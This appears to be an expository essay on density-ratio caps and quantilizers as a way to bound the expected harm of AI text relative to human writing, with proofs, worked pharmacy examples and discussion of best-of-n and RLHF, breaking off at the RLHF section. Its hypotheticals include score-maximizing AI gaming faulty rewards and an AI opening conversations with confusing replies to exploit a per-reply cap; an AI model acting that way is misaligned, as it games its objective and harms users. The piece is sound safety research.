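# Density-ratio bounds tying AI text to the distribution of human-written text

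## What a density-ratio bound on AI text says

A density-ratio bound limits how many times more often an AI system may produce any given text, harmful or not, than human writers would in the same situation. If the limit is 100, a reply that one person in a million would give may come from the AI at most once in ten thousand times. The average harm of the AI's text is then at most 100 times that of the human text, provided that a given text does the same harm whoever sends it. Its appeal for AI safety is that nobody has to predict how a reader will react.

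### Text as a probability distribution

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, the model computes a probability for every token that could start the reply. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats this for the next token until it draws one that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Replies often run to hundreds of tokens, so the probability of any single reply is tiny, but whoever runs the model can compute it.

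We have no such numbers for human writers, but we can imagine them. Suppose we asked a great many practising pharmacists the same question. Some replies would come back often, others rarely, and most possible strings of words never. The base distribution gives the probability that a chosen population of human writers would produce each possible text in reply to a given prompt. Nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting replies in an archive, because people write nearly every long reply once or never. Working systems therefore use a trained model as a stand-in, which brings its own difficulties.

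The density ratio of a text is the probability that the AI produces it divided by its probability under the base distribution of human-written text. A ratio of 1 means the AI writes the text as often as people do, and a ratio of 20 means it writes the text twenty times as often. If the AI can produce a text that no human would write, the ratio has no finite value.

Researchers in many sciences use the same ratio when they have samples from one process and a question about another. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these uses. Climate scientists, for instance, estimate how warming has changed the odds of a heat wave, and AI engineers use logs from an old version of a system to estimate what a new version would do. For sequences such as texts, the ratio is a product with one factor for each step. Chen and colleagues call a ratio with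 a finite ceiling "strong overlap" and place it at one end of a spectrum. They regard weaker overlap as normal for sequence data, so an AI whose text stays under a ceiling was most likely designed to do so.

### The bound itself

The ratio cap, written M, is the largest density ratio that the designer allows for any text. It cannot be less than 1. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one for both the AI and human writers, so the AI cannot produce every text less often than people do. At M = 1, the AI reproduces the human distribution exactly. A higher cap lets it depart from that distribution. At M = 100, for example, it can confine itself to any collection of replies that together make up at least 1% of the replies people give.

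The harm function gives each pair of prompt and text a non-negative number for the harm that the text does when someone sends it in reply to that prompt. The number may stand for money lost, for injuries, or for the chance of a serious incident. Everything that happens after the text leaves its sender goes into it, including who reads the text, whether they believe it and whom they tell. Baseline harm is the average of the harm function over the base distribution. Write A(y | x) for the probability that the AI answers prompt x with text y, H(y | x) for the probability that the human writers do, and h(x, y) for the harm. If A(y | x) ≤ M · H(y | x) for every text y, then

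Σ A(y | x) · h(x, y) ≤ M · Σ H(y | x) · h(x, y)

where both sums run over all possible texts. On the left stands the expected harm of the AI's text, and on the right M times the baseline harm. The proof is short and rests on the fact that no text can weigh more than M times as heavily in the AI's average as in the human one.

Suppose that the pharmacists' replies lead to one serious incident per million replies, and that the AI works under a cap of 100. The AI's replies then lead to at most one serious incident per ten thousand. The AI would reach that rate only if it sent the harmful replies 100 times as often as the pharmacists do. If it instead differed from the pharmacists by giving clearer or better-informed answers, the rate would be far lower.

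Whether one in ten thousand is tolerable depends on volume. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Over a billion replies, the pharmacists' rate would mean 1,000 serious incidents, and the ceiling would permit 100,000. Rates this low are also hard to detect by testing. The same paper describes queries for which a harmful output appears only after 10,000 or more samples, so a tester who finds nothing wrong in a few hundred replies has learned little about harm at such rates. This is one reason to want a limit that follows from how the system is built, in addition to tests of its output.

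### Why the bound needs no model of the reader

A mathematical guarantee usually relies on a model of the world. In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors named a family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". These approaches aim for high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees and have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

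This is reasonable to attempt for some machines. A power grid follows equations that engineers know, and software already has a formal meaning. The British research agency ARIA funds a programme along these lines. Its programme director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the domains that matter most are secure software, secure hardware and computer-controlled critical infrastructure. The programme set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers" with verified guarantees. Ammann now considers timely international consensus on that less likely, and the programme has turned towards tools for formal verification and societal resilience.

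Text is a harder case because it affects the world through its readers. "You can probably stop taking it now" may be sound advice or a fatal mistake, depending on the drug, the patient, and how much the patient trusts the source. A world model for a chatbot would have to capture all of these factors, which no formal model of human beings does.

Assuming the worst case doesn't give a useful safety guarantee for text, because for any sentence one can describe a reader who would respond to it with a catastrophe. Engineers who lack a model often do assume the worst. For example, a builder who does not know the load on a floor designs for the heaviest load that could occur. But a reader could have resolved to poison a reservoir if the next message on the screen contains the letter e. If the guarantee must cover that reader, even a train timetable is unsafe. Silence may be unsafe too, because another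 reader could have resolved to do the same if no message appears.

The density-ratio bound avoids the need to model the reader because the same unknown reader appears on both sides of the inequality. Whatever makes a sentence lead to an injury also does so when a pharmacist writes the sentence. Societies have lived with human text for a long time, and its average effects leave traces in complaints, court cases and hospital admissions. An estimate of that average replaces the reader model. The bound holds even if one of the readers is a would-be poisoner. Replies from human pharmacists would prompt him to act at some very low rate, and the AI's replies would do so at most M times as often.

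In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same asymmetry of knowledge for AI agents in general. They observe that the world's response to an agent's action is unknown, but the agent can compute exactly how often a candidate version of itself would take each action. If the world stays the same, only these frequencies change when the new version replaces the old one. They therefore take a version with a record of safe behaviour as the reference, weight each harm on its record by the density ratio, and choose the loosest cap that keeps the estimated harm within the user's declared tolerance. This method requires a record in which somebody has marked each harm, whereas the plain bound needs only the baseline average, or even a rough upper limit on it.

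The argument assumes that a text's harm depends only on the prompt and the text, so the same words do the same damage whether a person or a machine sends them. That may be wrong, because readers might trust a machine more or less than they trust a stranger. The guarantee is also relative to what people would have written instead, so where people often write harmful things, limiting the AI to a multiple of their harm gives no reassurance. Ammann's example of a safety specification uses a different baseline, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

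### Quantilizers

The argument comes from work on AI agents that choose actions, such as sending a text. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. She was criticizing the expected utility maximizer, an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. The score never quite covers everything the agent's operators care about. For example, a maximizer tasked with making money on the stock market ignores whether it causes a crash along the way.

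Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by some measure of usefulness. Given 1,000 replies from human writers to one question, a 0.1-quantilizer ranks them, keeps the best 100 and returns one of those at random. Each of those 100 is ten times as likely to be returned as it would be in a random pick from all 1,000, and the other 900 are never returned. So a q-quantilizer never produces any text more than 1/q times as often as the human writers do. Carey (2019) states this as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In the terms used above, M = 1/q.

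According to MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's result, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on its base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best of all strategies that keep costs within such a multiple. The announcement gives the example of an AI tasked with curing cancer. A badly designed score might rank first a plan to reduce cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If people would hardly ever propose the plan, a quantilizer will hardly ever choose it, whatever its score. MIRI acknowledged that much depends on how one specifies the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose many times in a row or when ordinary human actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

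Language models gave the proposal a base distribution that one can actually sample from, which it had lacked. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggested training a model on human text, prompting it with a task, sampling several answers and returning the best. He argued that a single sample is about as safe and as capable as a human, so it is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Taking more samples increases capability but, in his view, also increases danger. One commenter objected that quantilizers should be compared with systems that maximize a score, since they were never supposed to be safer than the model they draw from. As late as December 2024, *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, described the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable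 design. In 2026 Prinster and colleagues put a ratio cap into practice and tested it on tasks that included designing biological molecules.

### Three questions that decide its worth

The inequality is mathematically true whenever its conditions hold. Its practical value depends on which human writing should serve as the baseline, how small the multiple can be, and how much usefulness the AI loses by staying within the bound.

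Pharmacists at work and anonymous strangers on a forum have very different baseline harms, and the AI inherits the baseline of whichever group its designer picks. That choice can be hard to enforce. Jermyn imagines prompting a model to write as a good person would, and points out that the model may instead imitate someone who merely believes he is good. Studies of how often various kinds of human writing in large text collections contain harmful material are relevant here, as are studies of how closely a trained model matches the people whose writing it learned from.

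A cap on the density ratio can be valid but too large to be useful. If the baseline is one incident per million replies and the cap is one million, the bound is one incident per reply, which rules nothing out. Experiments with systems that enforce a cap show which values engineers can achieve, and for what text lengths.

A capped system is less useful when good answers are rare in the base distribution. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a program that can solve Sudoku puzzles by its own methods but usually makes an error when it imitates how people fill in the grid. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base distribution will seldom solve the puzzle unless the cap is very loose. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately faulty scores. Judged by true performance, they beat systems that maximized the faulty score in all three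 games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. Later measurements on language models compare answer quality with and without a cap.

All of this assumes that a text does the same harm when a machine sends it as when a person does. Observations of AI systems in public use can show whether people respond to an AI's words as they would to the same words from a person, and whether a rate of harm measured on human writing still applies when one system talks to millions of readers at once.

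## The proof that a ratio cap limits expected harm

### The derivation

The proof takes two lines. Fix a prompt x and suppose that the AI keeps to the cap, so that A(y | x) ≤ M · H(y | x) for every text y. Multiply both sides by the harm h(x, y), which is never negative, and then add up over all texts:

A(y | x) · h(x, y) ≤ M · H(y | x) · h(x, y)

Σ A(y | x) · h(x, y) ≤ M · Σ H(y | x) · h(x, y)

The sum on the right is the baseline harm for this prompt. Call it b(x).

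Let P(x) be the probability that the AI's next prompt is x. Multiplying the second line by P(x) and summing over all prompts shows that the AI's average harm per reply is at most M · Σ P(x) · b(x). If the cap varies by prompt, the bound becomes Σ P(x) · M(x) · b(x). For example, a pharmacy could set a cap of 1,000 for questions about opening hours and 10 for questions about doses.

The same P(x) appears on both sides, so the designer has to measure the baseline on the prompts the AI will receive. Suppose 1% of the questions pharmacists get are about dangerous drug combinations, one in 10,000 replies to those questions leads to an incident, and other replies never do. Pharmacists then average one incident per million replies. But if people ask the AI only the dangerous questions, its baseline is one in 10,000, and a cap of 100 permits up to one incident per hundred replies.

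A cap on every text is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every possible harm function. Suppose the AI sends some text more than M times as often as people do, and take a harm function that equals 1 for that text and 0 for every other. The AI's expected harm is then the probability that it sends the text, which is more than M times the human baseline, so the guarantee fails.

### What fails without each assumption

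The first line of the proof fails for any text whose harm is negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. A designer might run into this by scoring a text's net effect as a single number, with benefits counted as negative harm. Suppose that of 1,000 equally common human replies, 990 do a little good (harm −1) and 10 do harm 100. The average harm is 0.01, so a cap of 100 seems to limit the AI's average to 1. But the ten bad replies make up 1% of human text, so the cap would still let the AI send only bad replies, with an average harm of 100. In the human average, the small benefits offset almost all of the harm. If the designer counts beneficial replies as zero harm instead, the human average becomes 1 and the bound becomes 100, which the AI can reach but not exceed.

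MIRI's warning about ordinary actions that tend to be either very good or very bad applies here. For example, advice for or against a risky operation saves some patients and kills others, whoever gives it. The expected harm, counted without the benefit, is therefore high even for human advisers, so the bound is high too. Human advisers offset that harm with an equally large benefit, but a quantilizer may keep most of the harm while losing the benefit.

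The proof also uses the same harm function for human and machine senders. If the same words do up to r times as much harm when a machine sends them, the bound rises to r · M times the baseline.

The bound also fails, less obviously, when the AI knows something about the reader that the prompt leaves out. Suppose that one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin, and that pharmacists who cannot see the patients' records recommend it in 10% of their replies, so that one reply in a hundred does harm. An AI that can see the records might also recommend penicillin in 10% of its replies, but only to the allergic patients. Its density ratio for that advice, averaged over all patients, is 1, but it does ten times the harm. The prompt x must therefore include everything that influences the AI's choice of text. Once the prompt includes the record, the ratio for an allergic patient is 10, and the bound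 holds.

Lastly, the cap has to hold for every text. Suppose the AI breaks it only for some odd texts, which it sends with total probability ε. If the harm of a single text has a maximum, the expected harm is at most M times the baseline plus ε times that maximum. For the pharmacy AI under a cap of 100, exceptions in one reply per thousand raise the ceiling from 1 incident in 10,000 replies to 11 in 10,000. If the harm of a single text has no maximum, no guarantee remains. Carey proves this for any policy that ever takes an action absent from the human demonstrations.

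An AI can also break the cap with ordinary text. If a reply has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the base distribution, a human writes exactly that reply about once in 10^60 times. An AI that always gives it, because it scores best, has a density ratio of about 10^60. Carey draws a similar conclusion about algorithms that add a score for usefulness to a score for resemblance to humans and then take the single best action. When the possible actions form a continuum, each action has probability zero among the demonstrations, so these algorithms have no guarantee, however much weight they give to resemblance. To stay under the cap, a system has to choose at random from a large set of texts.

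### Why the quantilizer is the best policy under a cap

Taylor's optimality theorem concerns a designer who can rank texts by usefulness but knows nothing about their harm except its average over human text. The designer wants the policy that produces the most useful text while guaranteeing that the AI's expected harm is at most M times that average, whichever texts are harmful.

The backwards argument above settles half of the question, because the assurance requires a cap on every text. What remains is to spread a total probability of 100% over the texts so that their average usefulness is as high as possible, while no text gets more than M times its human probability. The solution is to raise the best text to its ceiling, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left. Here is the result for five possible replies at M = 10:

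| Reply, most useful first | Human writers | Ceiling at M = 10 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 150% | 50% |
| 4 | 30% | 300% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 500% | 0% |

This policy is the 0.1-quantilizer, because the best 10% of human text consists of every occurrence of replies 1 and 2 and a third of the occurrences of reply 3. Moving any probability to a less useful reply would reduce expected usefulness, and moving any to a more useful one would break the cap.

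The theorem leaves the size of M open. A designer who can express harm and usefulness in the same units can work out the best value. Suppose that the usefulness of human replies is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the baseline harm is 0.0002. The best 1/M of replies have an average usefulness of 1 − 1/(2M), so the guaranteed net value is

1 − 1/(2M) − 0.0002 · M

At M = 1, which is plain imitation of humans, this is 0.4998. It peaks at 0.98 for M = 50, falls to about 0.80 at M = 1,000, and drops below zero near M = 5,000. If all replies were about equally useful, imitation would be best, since departing from it would risk harm for no gain. The designer could raise the cap without limit if the baseline harm were exactly zero, because no text that people ever write would be harmful.

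All this assumes that the designer knows nothing more about harm, but in practice designers know a good deal. A designer who can recognize certain harmful replies can remove them before ranking the rest, which works better than quantilizing over all the replies. If the designer also knows that the usefulness score is least reliable at its highest values, it may be better to leave out the very top of the ranking.

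### Carey's extensions

Taylor assumes that the usefulness score can omit harms but not benefits, whereas Carey allows it to omit both. In Carey's setting, an action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer has written down, and an implicit reward, which the designer has not. The implicit reward is negative for hidden harm and positive for hidden benefit. The human demonstrations show only that its average over them is at least −k, so k limits the hidden harm of human behaviour, net of any hidden benefit. Carey then compares strategies by their guaranteed performance, the lowest that any implicit reward of this kind could produce.

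Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden harm may be arbitrarily large but hidden benefit never exceeds some amount c. The quantilizer's guaranteed performance is its average explicit reward minus (M · k + (M − 1) · c). Adding c to the harm of every text makes every harm nonnegative, so the two-line proof applies, and subtracting c from the resulting bound gives the formula. When c = 0, this is Taylor's result. For the 1,000 replies described earlier, in which 990 small benefits hid ten large harms, k is 0.01 and c is 1. At M = 100, the formula therefore subtracts 1 + 99 = 100, exactly the harm that the AI could do, and 99 of that comes from the term containing c. Even a modest hidden benefit in human text greatly weakens the guarantee on net performance, which is a good reason to count harm separately.

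The ranking changes when hidden harm never exceeds c per action but hidden benefit may be arbitrarily large. An adversary can then make the quantilizer lose c by assigning harm c to every text it might send, while keeping the human average at −k by assigning large benefits to the texts it never sends. A pure optimizer, which always takes the action with the highest explicit reward, also loses at most c but starts from a higher score. Pure imitation loses only k, and one of these two always guarantees at least as much as any quantilizer between them. Suppose the best action scores 10, human actions average 6 with k = 1, and a quantilizer averages 9. If c is 3, the optimizer guarantees 7, the quantilizer 6 and imitation 5. If c is 8, imitation still guarantees 5, while the optimizer guarantees 2 and the quantilizer 1.

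Carey's theorem about this case is too strong as printed. It caps every strategy's guarantee at the optimizer's and also at the imitator's. This cannot be right, because the optimizer and the imitator are themselves strategies, and one usually has a higher guarantee than the other. The algebra in the proof supports the weaker claim that no strategy guarantees more than the better of these two, which is enough to conclude that quantilizing is never the best choice here.

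This case is easily confused with one that matters more for text, in which harm ranges from zero to a known maximum and benefits are not counted. For example, if the harm function is the probability of a serious incident, it cannot exceed 1. The ratio cap still applies, and the expected harm is at most the lower of the maximum and M times the baseline.

When hidden harm and hidden benefit are both unlimited, only exact imitation of people keeps any guarantee about net harm. Every other policy sends at least one text more often than people do and at least one less often. Suppose that people send each of two texts 1% of the time, and that the AI sends the first 2% of the time and never sends the second. If the first does 1,000,000 units of harm and the second does an equal amount of good, the human average is zero but the AI's average harm is 20,000, and larger stakes would raise it without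 limit. Hidden harm and benefit may well be unlimited for a powerful AI working on open-ended tasks, whose side effects could be enormous in either direction. A ratio cap would still limit its harm counted separately from benefit, but wouldn't show that the AI is better on balance than the people it replaces.

### How tight the multiple is

The AI's harm can reach M times the baseline only if human harm is concentrated in a small part of human text. The filling procedure from Taylor's theorem gives the worst policy that a cap allows if texts are ranked by harm instead of usefulness. It raises the probability of the most harmful text to its ceiling, then that of the next most harmful, until no probability is left. The resulting policy picks at random from the most harmful 1/M of human text, so its expected harm is the average over that part, known as the tail average. In finance, the tail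 average is called conditional value at risk and measures, for example, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common human texts, of which 90 do harm 1, 10 do harm 100 and the rest do none. The total harm is 90 + 1,000 = 1,090, so the baseline is 0.109 per text. At M = 100 the AI can produce only the worst 100 texts, which are exactly the harmful ones, and its average harm is 10.9. At M = 1,000 it can produce only the worst ten, and its average harm is 100. If each of the 10,000 texts instead did harm 0.1, the baseline would be almost the same, but the AI's average harm would stay at 0.1 for any M because no text is worse than the others.

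| Human texts | Cap M | Baseline harm | M × baseline | Tail average (true worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 do harm 1, 10 do harm 100 | 100 | 0.109 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 90 do harm 1, 10 do harm 100 | 1,000 | 0.109 | 109 | 100 |
| All do harm 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| All do harm 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |

The multiple is exact whenever the harmful texts make up no more than 1/M of human text. In the first population they make up more than 1/1,000, so at M = 1,000 the bound of 109 is slightly too high. In the second population the bound is too high by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

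How much harm an AI could do under the cap depends on what causes the pharmacists' one incident per million replies. If each incident follows from a plainly wrong reply that few pharmacists would give, an AI under a cap of 100 could cause a hundred times as many. If instead every reply carries the same one-in-a-million risk, because any patient may misread any instruction, the AI cannot do worse than the pharmacists, whatever the cap. Someone who knows only the average can't tell which case applies and has to assume the first. Records of how severe the incidents were and which replies led to them would allow a lower ceiling on expected harm.

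Even where the multiple is exact, the AI's expected harm reaches it only if its selection favours the most harmful texts. A quantilizer selects for usefulness. If usefulness is unrelated to harm in the first population at M = 100, the 100 texts that the quantilizer keeps will contain, on average, 0.9 texts that do harm 1 and 0.1 that do harm 100, so the expected harm stays at the baseline of 0.109. If the ten worst texts all happen to rank among the 100 most useful, the average is at least 10. The cap limits the harm from that kind of coincidence, which could occur when a score rewards confident answers and the most dangerous answers are also the most confident.

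### Best-of-n

A true quantilizer has to know where the best fraction q begins. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n texts from the base distribution and returns the one that scores highest. Its density ratio never exceeds n. The method can return a given text only if at least one of the n draws produced that text. Each draw does so with probability H(y | x), so the probability that at least one of them does is at most n · H(y | x). Therefore

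A(y | x) ≤ n · H(y | x)

This argument doesn't use the scoring rule, so the bound is the same whether the scores come from a careful expert, a faulty program or an enemy. Suppose an enemy picks the most harmful of 100 draws from the population with ten very harmful texts. The chance of drawing at least one of those ten is about 9.5%, and the expected harm is about 10.1, just under the 10.9 that a cap of 100 allows.

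Best-of-n is somewhat less useful than a quantilizer with the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. With 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that none is in the best 1% of human text, in which case best-of-100 returns something worse. If usefulness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-100 averages 0.990 and the 0.01-quantilizer averages 0.995. Drawing more texts and choosing at random among the best few narrows the gap. A system that draws 1,000 texts and returns one of the best ten at random still has a density ratio of at most 100, because each drawn text has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned.

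The cap is n only if the number of draws is fixed beforehand. Some systems instead keep drawing until a text clears a quality bar, which divides the human probability of every text that clears the bar by the chance of clearing it. If one text in 10,000 clears the bar, the ratio for those texts is 10,000, even when the system succeeds on its third draw.

### Enforcing closeness with an evaluator

Best-of-n needs a base distribution to draw from. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a 2015 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes another way to get human-like behaviour. In the version hosted by the explanatory website Arbital, the scheme is a three-player game. A human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur, both attempt a task, and a second AI, Eva, tries to tell whose work is whose. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh always completes the task, but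 as far as that allows, he tries to pass for Arthur, so he settles on a way of working that Arthur can copy.

None of the players needs a function that measures harm. Christiano reasons that a human would very rarely do something catastrophic, so an evaluator able to recognize a catastrophe would take it as evidence that the AI was responsible, and Arthur would lose the round. The game can continue after training. Occasionally, the system pauses before an action takes effect, Hugh writes his own answer without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses who wrote which. She gains a point if she is right and loses one if she is wrong, and Arthur gets the opposite score.

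If Eva sees equal numbers of human and AI texts and judges them perfectly, she should assign a text with density ratio r a probability of r/(r + 1) of coming from the AI. Under a cap of 100, her confidence therefore can't exceed about 99%. If she is correctly 99.9% sure that a text came from the AI, its density ratio is about 999, which exceeds the cap.

The game is a weaker way to establish a cap than best-of-n, however. Eva learns from examples, so she learns almost nothing about a text that the AI sends once in a million replies, even though one such text may account for most of the harm. Hugh's adjustments also change the baseline to what he writes when he is trying to resemble a machine. When Eva can't tell the two players apart, the AI matches Hugh. Arbital describes the AI's ability as the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which may be well below either one. For example,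 if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the AI learns no way to move.

### The limited-output objection

A contributor to LessWrong objected in November 2021 that a quantilizer is just a perfect optimizer with limited output. The limit is log2(1/q) bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A 1/1,024-quantilizer corresponds to ten bits, and a cap of a million to about twenty. The contributor added that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory, so they should also reject quantilizing if it amounts to the same thing.

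Imagine a numbered list of strategies drawn at random. About one strategy in every 1/q is among the best fraction q, so a list a few times 1/q entries long will almost certainly contain one. An optimizer can identify that strategy by its number, which takes about log2(1/q) bits, so an optimizer with that much output does at least as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if someone can specify a strategy in n bits, roughly one in 2^n random strategies will happen to carry it out, so a quantilizer with q a little below 1/2^n does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy.

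The half about the numbered list holds for any base distribution, and best-of-n is an example. A system that picks one of 1,024 drafts makes a ten-bit choice, so its intelligence can contribute at most ten bits to that reply, however intelligent it is. Each doubling of the cap adds one bit and doubles the bound on harm.

The other half works only if the base distribution consists of random strategies, and human writing is far from random. Suppose a harmful instruction takes 20 bits to specify. It turns up about once in a million random strings, so a quantilizer with a cap of about a million could send it every time. If pharmacists would write it once in a trillion replies, the same cap lets the AI send it about once in a million. An optimizer that uses its 20 bits to choose among human drafts can send only something a human would have written, while one that can write any 20 bits it likes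 can send whatever 20 bits can express.

The choice of base distribution affects usefulness just as strongly. Random motor commands almost never get a robot to make coffee, so a quantilizer over random commands needs a tiny q to make any. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. If successes score higher than failures, a quantilizer that picks from the best quarter of their attempts succeeds every time, with a cap of only 4, or two bits of selection.

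The equivalence holds, but it doesn't show that quantilizers are unsafe, because their safety comes from the human drafts. The limit on output only keeps the AI from departing too far from those drafts. Bits are still the right quantity to watch, as the objection implies, because they add up across replies. A thousand replies at ten bits each give an optimizer 10,000 bits, enough for a short computer program.

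## How length, repetition and averaged distances weaken the guarantee

A cap that looks strict for single words can be very loose for a page of text, and looser still for a conversation. Most training methods for language models limit an average distance from a reference model instead of imposing a cap, so they leave rare texts almost unrestrained.

### Token ratios multiply

Because the density ratio of a text is the product of its tokens' ratios, small differences compound over a long text. Suppose at every step human writers would choose one token with probability 0.99, and the AI chooses it with probability 0.9999. The ratio at each step is 1.01. But over 1,000 tokens, human writers would produce that exact text about once in 23,000 attempts, and the AI would produce it about 90% of the time, so the text's density ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. With a ratio of 2 per token, the density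 ratio of a 100-token text is 2^100, or about 10^30.

The average ratio grows in the same way. Chen and colleagues show that if the step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average squared ratio over the base distribution, which equals the average ratio over the AI's own texts, is the single-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. So an AI whose ratio averages 1.01 per token averages about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, although a few texts with enormous ratios may account for most of that average.

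A longer text is also more likely to contain a token that no human would write at that point, and a single such token makes the density ratio of the whole text infinite. If the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a token at each step, about 63% of its 1,000-token texts will contain at least one.

### A cap per token, per text or per conversation

To guarantee a cap of 100 on a text of 1,000 tokens by limiting every token equally, a designer would have to hold each token's ratio to about 1.0046. The AI would then have almost no freedom at any token, even the one where it matters whether the next word is "take" or "avoid". A cap on the whole text would let the AI use the entire factor of 100 on that one word and write the rest as people would. Best-of-n allows this without tracking the ratio at each token, because it compares finished drafts.

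Some systems let the cap grow with the length of the text, as VALID does through length normalization. This allows long answers, but the multiple M for a long answer can be extremely large.

The proof works for any unit of text as long as the harm function is defined on the same unit. A cap on each reply is enough if one bad reply can do the damage, but the cap has to cover the whole conversation if the damage comes from the exchange as a whole, such as a slow build-up of false trust.

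The density ratio of a conversation is the product of the ratios of the AI's replies. The reader's messages cancel out if the probabilities of the reader's answers depend only on the words so far, not on who wrote them. Ten replies with a cap of 100 each therefore allow a ratio of up to 10^20. Keeping the whole conversation within 100, which is less than seven bits of selection, limits the geometric mean of the ten caps to about 1.58. A designer could use best-of-2 for a random 58% of the replies and a single draw for the others. Alternatively, the AI could use best-of-100 for the one reply where selection helps most and single draws for the other nine.

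### Repeated replies

Many harms add up. If every question comes from a new customer, and the answer to one customer doesn't affect another's question, the AI's total expected harm is at most M times that of pharmacists answering the same questions, no matter how many there are. Taylor considered series of independent decisions like these, in which both usefulness and harm add up.

Within one conversation, the cap still limits each AI reply to M times the rate at which pharmacists' replies would cause incidents at that point, but the AI's earlier replies can raise that baseline. Suppose 1% of pharmacists' first replies leave the patient unsure which of two tablets to take. In those conversations one follow-up in 10,000 leads to an incident, and in all others none do, so pharmacists' follow-ups cause one incident per million. An AI with a cap of 100 could open every conversation with a confusing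 reply. The baseline would then be one in 10,000, and the cap would allow one incident per hundred follow-ups, which is M², or 10,000, times the pharmacists' overall rate.

The designer can restore the multiple M by measuring the baseline in the AI's own conversations. The designer would interrupt a sample of them, ask pharmacists to write the next reply, and estimate the harm those replies would do. The bound on the harm from the AI's next reply is then M times that estimate. The estimate may be higher than the one for conversations between pharmacists and patients, and nobody can make it until the AI has held some conversations.

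The guarantee is weaker still for harms that need a whole sequence of replies. Suppose a patient comes to harm only if five replies in a row each raise the dose, and a pharmacist would raise it 1% of the time at each turn. Pharmacists would complete the sequence once in 10^10 conversations. An AI whose probability of giving each reply is capped at 100 times the pharmacist's could complete it every time. In general, with a cap of M per reply, an AI can be up to M^n times as likely as a human to produce a harmful sequence of n replies. This compounding is a good reason to heed MIRI's warning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

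The base distribution gives some protection here, because it depends on the conversation so far. A pharmacist who sees that the dose has gone up four times would probably be alarmed. If only one pharmacist in a million would raise it again, the AI can do so at most one time in 10,000. But the protection fails if each step looks innocent even to someone who has read the earlier ones.

### Quantilizing over many steps

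One way to avoid compounding is to treat an entire policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation that may come up, as a single action. Carey does this to fit multi-step games into the theory. A quantilizer that chooses among policies has one cap for the whole task, however many steps the task has.

A cap on the whole conversation can make the AI less useful than a cap on each reply. Suppose one human reply in ten is excellent. A cap of 10 per reply then lets an AI give ten excellent replies in a row. Only one human conversation in 10^10 would consist of ten excellent replies, so under a cap of 100 on the whole conversation, the AI could do this in at most one conversation in 10^8. A whole-conversation cap is also harder to implement, because a system can draft 100 reports and return the best, but it cannot hold 100 conversations with the same patient and keep one.

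*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which an agent moves between states and observes a reward from 0 to 1 in each, but the observed reward is false in a few states. In the simplest version, the agent can remain in any state. It visits all of them, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and rewards are spread widely enough, this agent falls short of the best possible average reward by at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize the observed reward can miss nearly all of the available reward.

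An agent usually cannot collect a high reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues explain why the obvious extension to this case, picking at random among high-reward policies, can fail. If many routes lead to a single corrupt state, most of the high-reward policies may pass through it, and the random choice only determines how the agent gets there. They instead choose policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, which restores a guarantee. They offer this method for theoretical purposes only, because it requires estimating the value of every policy.

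The failure is less serious when the base distribution consists of human behaviour. If people reach the corrupt state, by any route, in one task out of a million, a cap of 100 on the whole policy limits the AI to reaching it in at most one task out of 10,000. Everitt's problem returns if the base distribution often leads to that state, as a random collection of policies might.

### The averaged distances used in training

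Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, and subtract from that reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which serves as the reference model in place of human writers.

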